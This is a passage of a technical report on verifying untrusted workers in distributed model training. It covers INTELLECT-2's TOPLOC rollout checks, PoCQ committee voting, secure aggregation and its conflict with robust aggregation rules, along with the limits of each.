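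*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training run for a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Strangers' machines did most of the computation by generating the attempts, while trusted machines calculated all the gradients. Strangers therefore could not submit hostile gradients, but they could still submit fake attempts.

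To detect them, the team used a method called TOPLOC. While generating text, each worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its internal values with the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between graphics cards. This takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Recording the fingerprints slows workers by about 1%. Validators can check just a random sample, because workers do not know which attempts will be checked, and they lose rewards if caught.

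Further checks target particular ways of cheating. A formula assigns the problems so that workers can't choose easy ones. Workers might stop generating text early to save computation, so the validator accepts an ending only if the text has reached the maximum length or the model gave the end marker a probability above 10%. Another test checks whether a smaller model wrote the text. The finished model improved on QwQ-32B, which the team considered the best reasoning model of its size.

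These checks establish that an attempt came from the right model and the right problem, but they do not stop a worker from generating several attempts and submitting the one that suits it. Workers also calculate the rewards, and the listed check on rewards tests only whether they lie within set limits. An adaptive attacker could apparently report a false reward within those limits.

Recomputing gradients is impossible when workers' data must stay private. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) instead makes the checks on updates repeatable. Small committees of workers compare each update's size and direction with updates they already hold, then publish the numbers behind their votes so that others can recompute them and expose a member who lied. The system permanently removes workers only for provable violations and suspends those whose updates merely look unusual, since they may be honest.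 On medical images with unequal data, its precision in detecting bad updates was 49% higher than that of the best existing framework in the comparison. But the committees still judge updates statistically, so an attacker can still try to stay within the normal range.

### When the server may not see the updates

Most of the methods in this report need to examine individual updates, but those updates can reveal private data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) cites work that reconstructed training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

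In the usual version, each pair of workers agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose workers A, B and C have the values 2, 3 and 7. A and B agree on 50, A and C on −20, and B and C on 31. They send

- A: 2 + 50 − 20 = 32
- B: 3 − 50 + 31 = −16
- C: 7 + 20 − 31 = −4.

The masks cancel, so the sum is 12, the correct total. The median of the three messages is −4, which is unrelated to the median of the values. Krum's distances and FLTrust's angles are equally meaningless. If C adds a million to its value, the server can see that the total is wrong but not who is responsible.

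Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, add protection against a server that returns a false total. Workers check the result along a random direction, much as Gorbunov and colleagues' volunteers do. This proves that the server added correctly, but not that the workers reported their numbers honestly. Liao and colleagues assume that workers follow the protocol and treat Byzantine workers as a separate problem.

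A compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups, like those of Chen, Su and Xu, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Because the number of groups must exceed 2f, groups can have at most four members when n = 100 and f = 10. Each worker's update is therefore combined with only three others, some of which may come from workers colluding with the server. Drawing new groups each round, as bucketing does, weakens privacy further. If updates barely changed between rounds, the server could work out each worker's update from about five rounds of group sums.

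Other solutions keep the updates hidden from the server but require more computation. Norm bounding only requires checking that each update's length is below a limit, and a worker can prove this cryptographically without revealing the update. The proof does not show that the update points in a useful direction. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, but Liao and colleagues describe its overhead as prohibitive even for sums, and a median also requires comparisons.

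Gilbert proposes replacing the masks with noise, partly because a dishonest server can defeat secure aggregation by inventing workers. Each worker adds enough noise to hide its data, and the noise largely cancels in the average. The server can then see individual updates and apply a robust rule, but the noise makes the honest updates more spread out. If 100 workers each add noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1s, while the noise in Krum's output has the full s. Ten attackers hiding in that noise could shift the median by about 0.14s, in the same direction every round.
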